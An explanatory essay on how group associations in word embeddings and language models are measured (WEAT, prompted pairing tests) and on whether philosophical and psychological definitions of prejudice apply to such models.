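# Whether Statistical Group Associations in a Model Count as Prejudice

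## What a group association in a model is and how it is measured

A group association is a statistical link in a model between a social group and a trait, a job or an outcome. Models trained on human writing pick up many of these links because that writing mentions certain groups more often alongside certain jobs and traits. The term applies whether or not the link is accurate.

Turkish uses a single pronoun, "o", for men and women. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) reports that Google Translate at the time turned "O bir doktor" into "He is a doctor" and "O bir hemşire" into "She is a nurse". Because the Turkish sentences don't indicate gender, the program supplied it from patterns in its training text. Across 50 occupation words, it used "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter.

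People who agree that a model contains group associations still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with them. Some hold that the link between "nurse" and "she" is itself a harm, even before the model produces any text. Others think an accurate model needs the link, since most nurses are women and a reader who did not know this would misread a good deal of ordinary text. Still others think the link matters only when it changes what the model writes or decides about people.

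### How predicting text produces the link

Models learn group associations from co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near each other in text. It can be measured by counting, for every word in a large body of text, which other words appear within ten words of it. The counts for "nurse" will be high for "hospital" and "patient", and probably higher for "she" than for "he". This can happen simply because authors have mostly written about female nurses, without anyone writing down a rule about nurses and women.

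A word embedding compresses such counts into a vector for each word, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space. Words that appear in similar contexts get nearby points. Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors from a method called GloVe, computed from roughly 840 billion words of web text, with 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words. Researchers usually compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

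A model can link two words that never appear near each other if they appear near similar words. Suppose that "hygienist" never appears within ten words of "she" in the text, but does appear near "clinic", "receptionist" and "appointment". So does "nurse", which often appears near "she" as well. With only 300 numbers per word, the embedding can't record every pair separately, so it gives "hygienist" and "nurse" similar numbers, and "hygienist" ends up on the "she" side too. This compression also strengthens the signal. Caliskan and colleagues report that earlier pilot work with raw counts gave much weaker results.

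The language models behind today's chat systems are trained on a different task, with a similar effect. Given the start of a passage, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose (the figures are invented) that in the training text "The nurse said that" continues with "she" four times for every "he". The standard penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next word. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two pronouns incurs an average penalty of 0.69. One that gives 0.8 to "she" and 0.2 to "he" incurs 0.50, the lowest average any split can achieve, so training pushes the model toward this association.

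Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) accept in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that tracking the patterns of natural language is "not negative per se". They see a problem when the text is unfair or toxic, because a model that does well at its training task will reproduce the unfairness or toxicity. They add that models can exaggerate small imbalances in their data. The program that picks the words can also exaggerate an imbalance. If the text favors "she" four to one and the program always prints the most probable word, it will print "she" every time.

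### The Implicit Association Test

Researchers adapted the best-known measure of group associations in models from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which is a test for people. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the IAT in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. It infers the strength of an association from reaction times.

A participant sorts words that appear one at a time on a screen by pressing one of two keys. They first practice sorting flower names to one key and insect names to the other, then do the same with pleasant and unpleasant words. The experimenter then combines the two tasks, so that flowers and pleasant words share one key while insects and unpleasant words share the other. Finally, the experimenter swaps the pairing so that flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and most people respond more slowly. The difference between their average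 times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation, gives an effect size called Cohen's d. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Greenwald and colleagues ran three experiments. One used near-universal preferences, such as flowers over insects. Another compared Japanese and Korean participants, whose associations with the two nationalities differed in the expected way. In the third, White participants who described themselves as unprejudiced still sorted faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words. An association can evidently appear in someone who disavows the attitude it seems to express, and much of the later argument about models is about whether something comparable is true of them.

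Psychologists still dispute what the slowdown reflects. Part of it may come from the effort of switching between two sorting rules, or from negative words standing out more. They also dispute how well a person's score predicts that person's behavior.

### The same test on word vectors

Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It needs four lists of words. Two are target sets, X and Y, of equal size (say, two sets of occupations). The other two are attribute sets, A and B (say, female words and male words). For each target word w the test computes how much closer w lies to A than to B:

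$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

It then compares the average score in X with the average score in Y and divides by the spread of the scores over all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows the steps. Let A contain only "she", at (1, 0), and B only "he", at (0, 1). Let X contain "nurse" and "librarian", and Y "carpenter" and "engineer", with the invented coordinates that follow. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine with "she" is the first coordinate and the cosine with "he" is the second.

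| Word | Vector | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| librarian | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| carpenter | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| engineer | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The average score is 0.44 in X and −0.44 in Y, a difference of 0.88. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation as the denominator of d. The four squared scores add up to 1.0048; dividing by three and taking the square root gives 0.579. So d = 0.88 / 0.579, or about 1.52.

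The test checks whether chance could produce such a result by splitting the target words into two equal-sized sets in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits that separate the words at least as well as the real one. Four words allow six splits, and only the real one reaches this difference, so the p-value is 1/6, which is far from significant despite the large d. Two sets of eight words, the smallest that Caliskan and colleagues used for names and gender, allow 12,870 splits, so a clean separation can be highly significant.

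The formula limits d to at most 2, however biased the vectors are. It also makes d independent of the scale of the scores. If all four scores in the table were a tenth of their size, d would still be 1.52, because the denominator would shrink along with the numerator. A high value therefore shows that the two sets of words separate cleanly, but the gap between them may be tiny.

### What Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found

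Caliskan and colleagues published the finished version of their paper in *Science* in April 2017. They had looked for IATs that studied general social attitudes and for which lists of words (as opposed to pictures) were available, and they reproduced every association they tested. Human and embedding results stood side by side in their summary:

| Association tested | People in the IAT | Human d | Embedding d |
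|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Math with male terms, arts with female terms | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
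| Mental disease temporary, physical disease permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the results in the first and third rows, where the embedding's p-values were below 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. For the name test, the researchers dropped some African American names that were too rare in the web text and randomly removed the same number of European American names to keep the lists equal in length.

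They also tested the names from a field experiment on hiring. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Résumés with European American names drew 50% more interview offers than those with African American names. In the embedding, the two groups of names also differed in pleasantness, with a d of 1.50 on one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 on a shorter one. The match between the employers' choices and the word vectors is suggestive, but it cannot establish that language caused those choices.

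In the 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues repeated every test on vectors from another method, word2vec, trained on Google News, and again found large and significant effects.

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of the human and embedding effects in the table, because the "subjects" of their tests are words. For careers and families, d is 1.81 for the embedding and 0.72 for people, but this doesn't show that the embedding is two and a half times as biased. The human samples consist of people, who differ from each other and whose reaction times are noisy, and this variation lowers d. An embedding is a single object, and its d depends on how much the chosen words vary, so replacing a few ambiguous names with more typical ones could raise d without any change in the model. In each row, though, the embedding's association is in the same direction as people's.

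Later work found technical faults as well. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results and cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) also reports that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present but cannot show that it is absent. Because WEAT averages scores, d would be zero if X and Y each held one word with a score of 0.68 and another with −0.68, even though every word in the test had a strong gender association.

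### From word vectors to chat models

WEAT assumes that each word has one fixed vector. In newer language models, a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, so researchers had to measure something else. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) put words from the WEAT lists into template sentences such as "T likes A" and scored the log probabilities the model gave to the words. This method requires access to the probabilities, and companies that sell chat models often keep a model's internals private.

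Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, use only what any user can see, the text that comes back. Their prompt gives the model two group terms, for instance the names Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, and asks it to write one of the two names after each word. Half of the words fit a stereotype about one group (such as "wedding") and half fit a stereotype about the other (such as "office"). The score is

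$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)} - 1$$

where N(s, X) is the number of words from list X that the model paired with the name s. If all seven wedding words go to Julia and all seven office words to Ben, the score is 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1. An even mixture gives 0 and a complete reversal of the stereotype gives −1.

Bai and colleagues print one answer in which GPT-4 had to attach "white" or "black" to eight positive and eight negative words. It wrote "white" after all the positive words and "black" after all the negative ones, which gives a score of 1. In another answer, it assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the girls' subjects were in the arts and humanities and five of the boys' were in science or mathematics, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

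In 2024, Bai and colleagues ran these tests on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2. Across about 33,600 prompts, the average score was clearly above zero, both overall and for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. The exceptions were names of Asian and Hispanic origin. Larger models tended to score higher. Yet GPT-4 did almost perfectly on the usual benchmarks. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to settle the answer, it correctly declined to pick one 98% of the time. These models have since been superseded, so the numbers are out of date, but the procedure still works on any current chat model because it needs only a prompt and a reply.

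Prompted pairing and vector tests measure related but not identical things. OpenAI does not release GPT-4's vectors, so Bai and colleagues compared its answers with scores from two OpenAI embedding models. The two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging over the prompts for each stereotype.

The new test's prompt forces a choice between two terms for every word, so a slight lean could in principle produce a score of eight out of eight. Bai and colleagues vary the wording and the order of the words and average over many runs. This guards against accidents of phrasing, but it does not prevent the forced choice from exaggerating a slight lean. They also caution against comparing their scores with human IAT scores, because the IAT measures reaction times and their test collects explicit answers.

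### What a score leaves open

Both formulas use only quantities from inside the model, so a score doesn't show whether an association is true of the world. They score the association of "nurse" with "she" in the same way as that of African American names with "unpleasant." Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender associations of occupation words closely track US labor statistics, but no statistic could show that a set of names is unpleasant.

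These measures also cannot detect endorsement, which means accepting a generalization as true or as a fit basis for judgment. A sentence attacking the idea that women are bad at math puts "women" near "math" and "bad", as does a sentence asserting it, so the counts do not distinguish the two. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) similarly argues that WEAT mixes the explicit and implicit bias of the people who wrote the text and so measures neither properly. Prompted pairing has the same problem. A sociologist who rejects every racial stereotype might fill in the list exactly as GPT-4 did if she thought the task was to pair words that American culture associates. GPT-4 also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". It is not obvious which of the two behaviors, if either, should count as the model's attitude, and the score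 does not help to decide.

A score also doesn't show whether the association affects anything. In the translation case it apparently did, since the gender association of an occupation's vector almost perfectly predicted the pronoun that Google Translate printed. Caliskan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words. Because the vectors associate European American names more strongly with pleasantness, a review that named a European American actor would get a better rating than an otherwise identical review that named an African American one. In other cases the association may have no effect. Bai and colleagues did find that higher pairing scores went with more skewed choices in matching decision tasks, but they needed a separate experiment to show this. In their 2017 paper, Caliskan and colleagues call the associations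 "stereotyped" and reserve "prejudiced" for actions taken on them.

The literature distinguishes two ways in which an association can hurt people when it reaches a model's output. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction in 2017, and Crawford presented it that December in a keynote at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A representational harm affects how a group is portrayed or understood, for example when a system demeans or stereotypes it. Weidinger and colleagues cite GPT-3, an early large language model, which completed a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place with a shooting at a cartoon contest. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019), summarizing the 2017 work, describes an allocative harm as the withholding of opportunities or resources from certain people or groups.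 A standard example is Amazon's experimental program for ranking job applicants, which marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Its developers corrected for that word, but the program continued to disfavor women because the company's past hiring had done so, and Amazon abandoned the project.

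## What prejudice is, and which definitions a model could meet

Most people would call Amazon's recruiting program biased, but fewer would call it prejudiced, because that word usually describes a state of mind and carries an accusation. Calling a model prejudiced means more than saying it contains a group association, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about what else prejudice requires. Under one of their definitions, only something with feelings can be prejudiced, while another is so broad that an insurer's pricing formula almost meets it.

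### Dislike based on a faulty generalization

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport defined prejudice as "an antipathy based on a faulty and inflexible generalization", and many later authors start from this definition. In *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange* (2004), Tetlock and Arkes turn it into three tests: antipathy, rigidity and erroneous belief.

Suppose a landlord dislikes foreign tenants because he believes they don't pay their rent, and he still believes it after ten years of foreign tenants who paid on time. He meets all three of Allport's tests. If he had dropped the belief when the tenants paid, he would have been mistaken but not prejudiced in Allport's sense. He would also not be prejudiced in that sense if he held on to the belief but bore foreigners no ill will.

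This last result strikes many psychologists as wrong. Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004) argue in *No Place for Nostalgia in Science* that their field has dropped the requirement of antipathy, mostly because of research on women. Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic found in 1989 that attitudes toward women were overwhelmingly positive. Women still faced discrimination, particularly when they stepped outside the roles expected of them. Peter Glick and Susan Fiske called one form of this "benevolent sexism" and measured it in several countries. An example would be a manager who admires women but never promotes them because he wants to spare them the stress.

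Tetlock and Arkes accept that positive attitudes can coexist with unequal pay, but they argue that the pay gap does not show that the people who set the pay are prejudiced, because economists have spent decades trying to separate its causes. This is a fair objection to inferring prejudice from pay statistics. It doesn't apply to the manager, because the example includes the manager's reason for passing women over.

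Whether prejudice requires antipathy matters for models because something without feelings could meet a definition that doesn't require it. It also affects how to interpret an association test. Amodio and Devine (2006) distinguish implicit stereotyping, which links a group to a trait, from implicit evaluation, which links it to good or bad. They note that the two usually occur together in measures of racial bias, since the most commonly reported stereotypes of African Americans are negative. In word vectors, the link between "nurse" and "she" is a stereotype with no obvious hostility. The link between African American names and unpleasant words is an evaluation, so it has at least the content of an antipathy.

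### Keeping a belief against the evidence

Other philosophers emphasize Allport's word "inflexible". Vinten's *On Prejudice* (2025) summarizes the standard view that a judgment made in advance becomes a prejudice only if the person keeps it despite new knowledge that ought to overturn it, and is to blame for keeping it. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the usual reference, is about speakers whom others disbelieve because of who they are. Fricker describes the prejudice behind this disbelief as a disparaging generalization about a group, one that resists counter-evidence because of a morally bad emotional investment. A landlord, for example, might not want to be wrong about foreigners.

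Endre Begby denies that prejudice requires any such fault in reasoning. A boy in an isolated valley might hear from his parents, teachers and schoolbooks that the people across the river steal. These sources have been right about farming, medicine and geography, and he has no reason to distrust them about this. If he believes them, as a sensible child should, he acquires a prejudiced belief. In his 2021 book, *Prejudice*, Begby concludes more generally that in a sufficiently distorted setting "there may just be no rational path to true belief". McKenna notes in a review of the book that Begby still holds prejudiced beliefs to be usually, or even always, false. Begby instead disputes that the believer must be unjustified.

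*The Epistemology of Prejudice* (Begby, 2013) gives two reasons why meeting a few honest people from across the river might not correct the boy. First, prejudices are typically generic judgments, not claims about every member of a group. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is a generic judgment that is true even though most mosquitoes don't carry malaria, so a harmless mosquito does not refute it. Second, once a prejudice has become a background belief, it influences how a person interprets new evidence, "quite reasonably" in Begby's view. If a man from across the river returns a lost purse, the boy may conclude that the man was afraid of being caught.

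Someone may still be accountable for the result. *Prejudiced Belief*, a Cardiff University blog post, grants that it seems unfair to blame a person for a belief that her evidence strongly supported, but denies that her victims must simply accept their situation.

Begby's account fits machine learning better than Fricker's, because a model is in much the same position as the boy. It learns from whatever text its developers supply and can't seek out other evidence. The philosopher Jessie Munton makes a similar point about eyesight. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, the write-up of a podcast interview, reports her interest in cases where a visual system works as well as it can and still produces something that looks like prejudice, because it learned from a skewed sample.

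Experiments can partly answer whether a model resists counter-evidence. It is better to test this by putting counter-evidence in the prompt, because the fact that a model's parameters stay fixed after training doesn't count as resistance. For example, a passage might introduce a nurse named David, call him "he" twice, and then break off at "The nurse said that". A model that continues with "he" has let the evidence override the general association of nurses with women. If it instead continued with "she" across many such passages, it would meet the requirement of rigidity, at least in a behavioral sense.

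People do not always pass a comparable test. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, a psychological study, participants learned facts about a particular man and woman that made the base rates for their sexes irrelevant. Participants' explicit beliefs reflected these facts, but their implicit beliefs still reflected the base rates.

### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

The psychologist Patricia Devine distinguished knowing a stereotype from believing it, which earlier research had often failed to do. In 1989, she published three studies of White American students whom a questionnaire had sorted into more and less prejudiced groups. In the first, she asked students to list the content of the cultural stereotype of Black Americans, and both groups produced much the same list. In the second, she flashed words on a screen too briefly for students to identify them. Students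 shown many words related to the stereotype then judged a man's ambiguous behavior to be more hostile, and the effect was as strong in the less prejudiced group as in the other. In the third, students anonymously wrote down their own thoughts about Black Americans. The less prejudiced students mostly rejected the stereotype and wrote about equality, while the more prejudiced students gave more of its content as their own opinion.

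Devine concluded that nearly everyone in a society learns its stereotypes well enough that they come to mind automatically. In this view, prejudice means endorsing the stereotype. A person who does not endorse it may still have to override it, much as someone who has given up a bad habit still feels the urge.

Wittenbrink, Judd and Park (1997), in *Evidence for Racial Prejudice at the Implicit Level*, flashed the word BLACK or WHITE outside participants' awareness and then timed how quickly they recognized other words. The strength of participants' stereotypic associations correlated with the racial attitudes they reported on questionnaires. If these automatic responses reflected only shared cultural knowledge, more and less prejudiced people should have responded alike.

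### The dispute over cultural knowledge

Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock used the distinction to criticize the Implicit Association Test in a 2004 article that asked whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would fail it. Jackson had campaigned for Black Americans for decades, but he had seen the same films and newspapers as everyone else. A person might quickly pair Black names with unpleasant words because she knows that her society often does, even if she rejects the association. A score on the test would therefore not establish prejudice. They added that negative reactions might come from shame or guilt about racial injustice, and that some judgments psychologists count as prejudiced might be rational uses of base rates.

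Banaji and colleagues, including Anthony Greenwald, one of the test's inventors, reply that no unconscious attitude could be endorsed. To endorse a view is to approve of it openly. An implicit attitude is by definition one that the person cannot inspect or control, so asking whether she endorses it makes as little sense as speaking about "a dog endorsing a bone".

Banaji and colleagues also reject a sharp distinction between a person and her culture. Infants in South India, like infants elsewhere, spit out very hot pickles, but they learn from the people around them to love the pickles. The liking comes from the culture, but nobody would say that a woman who eats pickles with every meal merely knows her culture approves of them. Banaji and colleagues think the same holds for a learned preference for White people.

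The pickle example shows that an attitude can come from a culture and still be one's own, but not that everything a person learns from a culture is an attitude. The same woman may know that Americans eat turkey at Thanksgiving without having any feelings about turkey. Her liking for pickles is hers because it affects what she does, so the argument depends on whether IAT scores predict behavior.

Banaji and colleagues think implicit associations predict discriminatory behavior. They cite a review of 86 samples, then unpublished, in which implicit measures predicted discrimination against social groups better than questionnaires did, though questionnaires better predicted people's choices of consumer goods. The discrimination included unfriendliness toward African Americans and gay men, lower marks for an essay by a Black author, and willingness to cut the budgets of Jewish or Asian student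 organizations.

Tetlock and Arkes call this the most promising of their opponents' evidence, but they suspect that "discrimination" is defined too broadly here. Their position would be weakened, they say, if IAT scores predicted unequal treatment of equally qualified people in jobs, housing or school admissions. They also complain that implicit prejudice researchers can explain any outcome. If IAT scores agree with questionnaires, the researchers say both measure prejudice. If the two don't agree, they say the IAT measures something questionnaires miss, and if the two point in opposite directions, they say people must be overcompensating.

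The two sides are closer than their tone suggests on whether an automatic preference makes someone prejudiced. The website where the public can take the IAT stated that many people who show an automatic preference for White people are not prejudiced, if "prejudiced" means endorsing negative attitudes and discriminatory behavior. But it added that such people might discriminate when they relaxed their efforts not to.

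Banaji and colleagues disagree more deeply with Arkes and Tetlock about base rates. Banaji and colleagues consider a task in which people pick out likely criminals from a list of names that suggest ethnicity. Arkes and Tetlock regard some reliance on race here as rational. Banaji and colleagues ask which figure a rational participant would try to match. They list eight candidates, including the share of Black names in the population and among people arrested, convicted or in prison. No ordinary participant knows these figures or could do the sums. Banaji and colleagues also accuse participants of a logical error, since "some members of the group are criminals" implies nothing about a given member. That charge seems too strong. A person who concludes only that one name is somewhat more likely than another to be a criminal's has not confused "some" with "all", although it may still be unjust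 to treat someone according to such a probability.

The two sides also disagree about what kind of word "prejudice" is. Banaji and colleagues think psychologists have gradually learned more about prejudice, as they did about memory when they discovered that people can be influenced by events they don't recall. Tetlock and Arkes think the word has a moral component that no experiment can supply. A researcher can establish that a reaction time fell from 3,290 to 3,260 milliseconds, but not that a person with this reaction time deserves censure. Tetlock and Arkes expect liberals to make this moral claim more readily than conservatives.

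Later reviews have not ended the argument. Uhlmann, Poehlman and Nosek (2012) favored the view that automatic associations are personal attitudes over two versions of the cultural explanation. In one version, cultural knowledge contaminates the measurement and has little to do with how the person acts. In the other, people act on that knowledge because they use other people's attitudes as a guide. Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) describe implicit prejudice as a popular idea with little theoretical or practical value. Nosek and Tetlock had both taken part in the original exchange, so neither assessment comes from a neutral party.

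### Prejudice without a prejudiced belief

In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, Munton argues that certain important forms of prejudice consist entirely in how easily different pieces of information come to mind, a pattern she calls a salience structure. A person is prejudiced against a group when her salience structure is "unduly organised" around that group. This requires neither belief nor hostility. The information may be accurate and well founded, and the prejudice need not show in anything she does.

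Suppose two neighbors know the same facts about the immigrants in their town, including how many work in the hospital, how many have children at the school, and how many the police arrested last year. One neighbor recalls whichever fact is relevant to the conversation, while the other thinks of the arrests every time, even when the subject is the school play. The second neighbor can still count as prejudiced on Munton's account. She explains "unduly" in epistemic terms, so the fault lies in how poorly this pattern of attention serves the person's understanding, and not only in its moral effects.

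In a language model, the more probable a continuation is, the more accessible it is. When GPT-3 completed the sentence about two Muslims with a shooting, it may not have relied on any false claim. Violent continuations were too probable. Munton has discussed how salience and the ordering of information bear on search engines, which are not minds.

Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, defends a functional account of social bias in general in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (2024). The account defines a bias by what it does and leaves open how a mind carries it out. On her view, a social bias takes some mental states as inputs and returns others as outputs, in a way that mimics reasoning from membership in a social group.

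In one of her examples, the input is that Mary is a woman and the output is that Mary is unsuited to a mathematics program. One person might reach that output because they believe women are bad at math. Another might not believe this, even unconsciously, but still tend to draw the same conclusion about women. Searching the second person's beliefs would not reveal the bias, because it lies in the inference rather than in a premise. People follow rules of logic in the same way. Someone can conclude that the street is wet from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "it rained" without having formulated the rule that permits this.

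Johnson's framework clearly can be applied to models, since a model may contain no sentence about women and math and still produce the output that such a sentence would support. Strictly, though, the framework requires mental states as inputs and outputs, and whether any model has them is controversial. It also covers harmless and even useful biases, so it isn't enough on its own to distinguish prejudices from other biases.

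Johnson associates bias with underdetermination, where the evidence does not settle the answer and something else has to. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, objects in *In Defense of Bias* that many standard cases of bias are not like this. For example, a referee who saw a foul but ignored it because he favors the home team had all the evidence he needed.

### Prejudice defined by its consequences

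Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, who built the word-vector test, defined prejudice without reference to minds. In the first draft of their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), they use "bias" to mean any prior information, which they regard as necessary for intelligence. They call harmful biases "prejudice" and say it is "identifiable only by its negative consequences".

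They infer that no algorithm could remove prejudice on its own. In their vectors, the link between flowers and pleasantness is mathematically the same kind of fact as the link between European American names and pleasantness. The vectors don't show that the first link is harmless while employers have turned people away over something like the second. Recognizing that difference requires knowledge of the society the words come from.

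The draft leaves it unclear whose harm counts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that the vectors have absorbed "prejudice" from ordinary language, although the vectors they tested had not yet been used to reject anyone. They seem to mean that this kind of association has done harm before, since they call a bias problematic when it derives from precedents known to be harmful. The 2017 version is stricter and uses "prejudiced" only for actions, so a file of word vectors is not prejudiced until someone uses it. On the broader reading, the file can contain prejudice even if nobody has ever opened it.

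A definition by consequences also seems to exclude prejudiced people who never get the chance to act. A castaway who despises an ethnic group but will never meet another person does no harm, yet most people would call him prejudiced. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues could answer that consequences are only how we *identify* prejudice, so his might exist even if no one could detect it. But then they would have to explain what his prejudice consists of.

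### What carries over to a model

If models have no feelings, they can't meet Allport's definition of prejudice, which requires antipathy. A model can produce hostile sentences, but this doesn't show that it feels hostility, since an actor can say the same sentences without feeling any. Arkes and Tetlock suggested that a participant's negative reaction on a test might express shame about racism instead of prejudice. Nobody needs to consider that explanation for a set of word vectors, because word vectors don't feel shame.

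Theories that explain prejudice by loyalty to one's own group don't apply directly to a model, because a model belongs to no group. The psychologist Marilyn Brewer argued that prejudice may arise without any hatred of outsiders, because people reserve admiration and trust for their own group. A model can still pick up preferences that began as group loyalty among the people who wrote its training text. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suspected that the people who wrote theirs were disproportionately American.

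The objection that a test measures cultural knowledge is stronger against word vectors than against people. People have their own experiences, and two people from the same town can score differently on the IAT. Banaji and colleagues argue from this variation that the scores reflect individuals. Word vectors summarize the writing of many people, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare their test to an IAT averaged over a population. Their test measures something closer to the culture than to any one person's attitude.

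A chat assistant is a harder case because people can compare its answers with its choices. If it rejects a stereotype in its answers but follows it in its choices, it resembles Devine's less prejudiced students, who rejected a stereotype in considered answers but responded to it automatically. If an attitude can be a person's own even though she learned it from her culture, as in the pickle example, then developers' training alone is no reason to dismiss the assistant's rejection of the stereotype. By the same reasoning, coming from the web doesn't stop its associations from being its own.

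Tetlock and Arkes's complaint about untestable explanations also applies to assistants. If a researcher takes a stereotyped answer as evidence of hidden bias and an unstereotyped one as evidence that training has covered the bias up, no result could count against her claim. To make the claim testable, she would have to say beforehand what a model without the bias would do.

The dispute about base rates changes more when applied to a model. Unlike participants in the criminal-names task, a text predictor has a definite target, which is how often words follow each other in the training text. That is not one of the eight targets that Banaji and colleagues list. A model that predicts text about crime very well can therefore still be a poor guide to who commits crime.

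People who call a model prejudiced also usually mean to criticize its developers. Tetlock and Arkes want a heavy burden of proof because people who hear that they are prejudiced feel censured. Developers can feel this, whether or not a model can.

### Six accounts applied to six cases

The table applies each account to the same six cases. The census table gives the share of women in each occupation. The encyclopedia entry states that many people have believed women are bad at math and that this belief is false. The actuarial formula sets higher car insurance premiums for young men because they have made more claims. The word vectors are the ones Caliskan and colleagues tested. The text predictor has learned only to continue passages of text. The assistant rejects stereotypes when asked but reproduces them on association tests, as GPT-4 did. "Open" means that the answer depends on something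 about the model that would have to be established.

| Case | Allport: antipathy | Fricker and Begby: resistance to evidence | Munton: salience | Devine: endorsement | Johnson: function (any social bias) | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census table | No | No | No | No | No | Only if its use does harm |
| Encyclopedia entry | No | No | No | No | No | Only if its use does harm |
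| Actuarial formula | No | No | Possibly | The insurer may; the formula does not | Yes, if inputs need not be mental | If the premiums do harm |
| Word vectors | No | No | Possibly | No | Not until a program uses them | Yes if past harm counts; otherwise depends on use |
| Text predictor | No | Fricker: no. Begby: open | Open | No | Yes, if inputs need not be mental | Yes if past harm counts; otherwise depends on use |
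| Assistant | No | Fricker: no. Begby: open | Open | Open | Yes, if inputs need not be mental | Yes if past harm counts; otherwise depends on use |

The encyclopedia entry is not prejudiced on Munton's account, because it mentions the stereotype where a reader would look for it. An encyclopedia that mentioned the stereotype in every biography of a female mathematician would be prejudiced on that account, even if each mention were accurate.

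The actuarial formula literally meets Johnson's functional description, since it takes in a man's age and sex and produces a judgment about his risk. The insurer endorses a generalization by treating it as a fit basis for judgment, but it need not dislike young men or ignore new claims. On Munton's account, the formula becomes suspect if it gives sex a large role when the insurer has better information, such as the driver's own record. People do sometimes call rules prejudiced. Hear This Idea suggests they might say this of a harsh immigration policy even if the officials who carry it out have no false beliefs.

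Word vectors do not meet Johnson's account of prejudice because they are stored numbers and draw no conclusions. Google Translate did draw a conclusion when it translated a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a nurse as a sentence about a woman. Vectors alone might meet Munton's description if gender affects the arrangement of occupation words more than it should, but someone would first have to say how much gender should affect it.

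A text predictor does not endorse what it writes in the way Devine's students endorsed their opinions. It can continue a sexist's speech in one passage and a feminist's reply in the next, and its training rewards it for doing both well. When it writes "she" after "nurse", it is using a generalization about nurses to predict text, not to judge them. Fricker's account requires emotional investment, which excludes the predictor. Begby's account could apply if the predictor's internal patterns can count as beliefs and if they persist despite evidence that should have overridden them.

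It is unclear whether the assistant is prejudiced under the endorsement definition, because it rejects the stereotype in its answers but its associations match it. If that rejection is its considered position, Devine would place it with the less prejudiced students. But if it also recommended men for technical jobs when the candidates were equally qualified, it would be treating the stereotype as an acceptable basis for judgment, whatever it said when asked.

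Much of the disagreement in the table is about what "prejudice" means. Anyone can read the actuarial formula and see what it does, yet the accounts disagree about whether it is prejudiced. The flat "no" in Allport's column also comes from his definition. A defender of Allport and a defender of Johnson could agree about every number inside a text predictor and every sentence it produces, and still disagree about whether to call it prejudiced, because Allport's definition requires hostility and Johnson's covers a wider class of things. Better measurement will not resolve that disagreement, and Tetlock and Arkes would add that choosing a definition involves a moral judgment.

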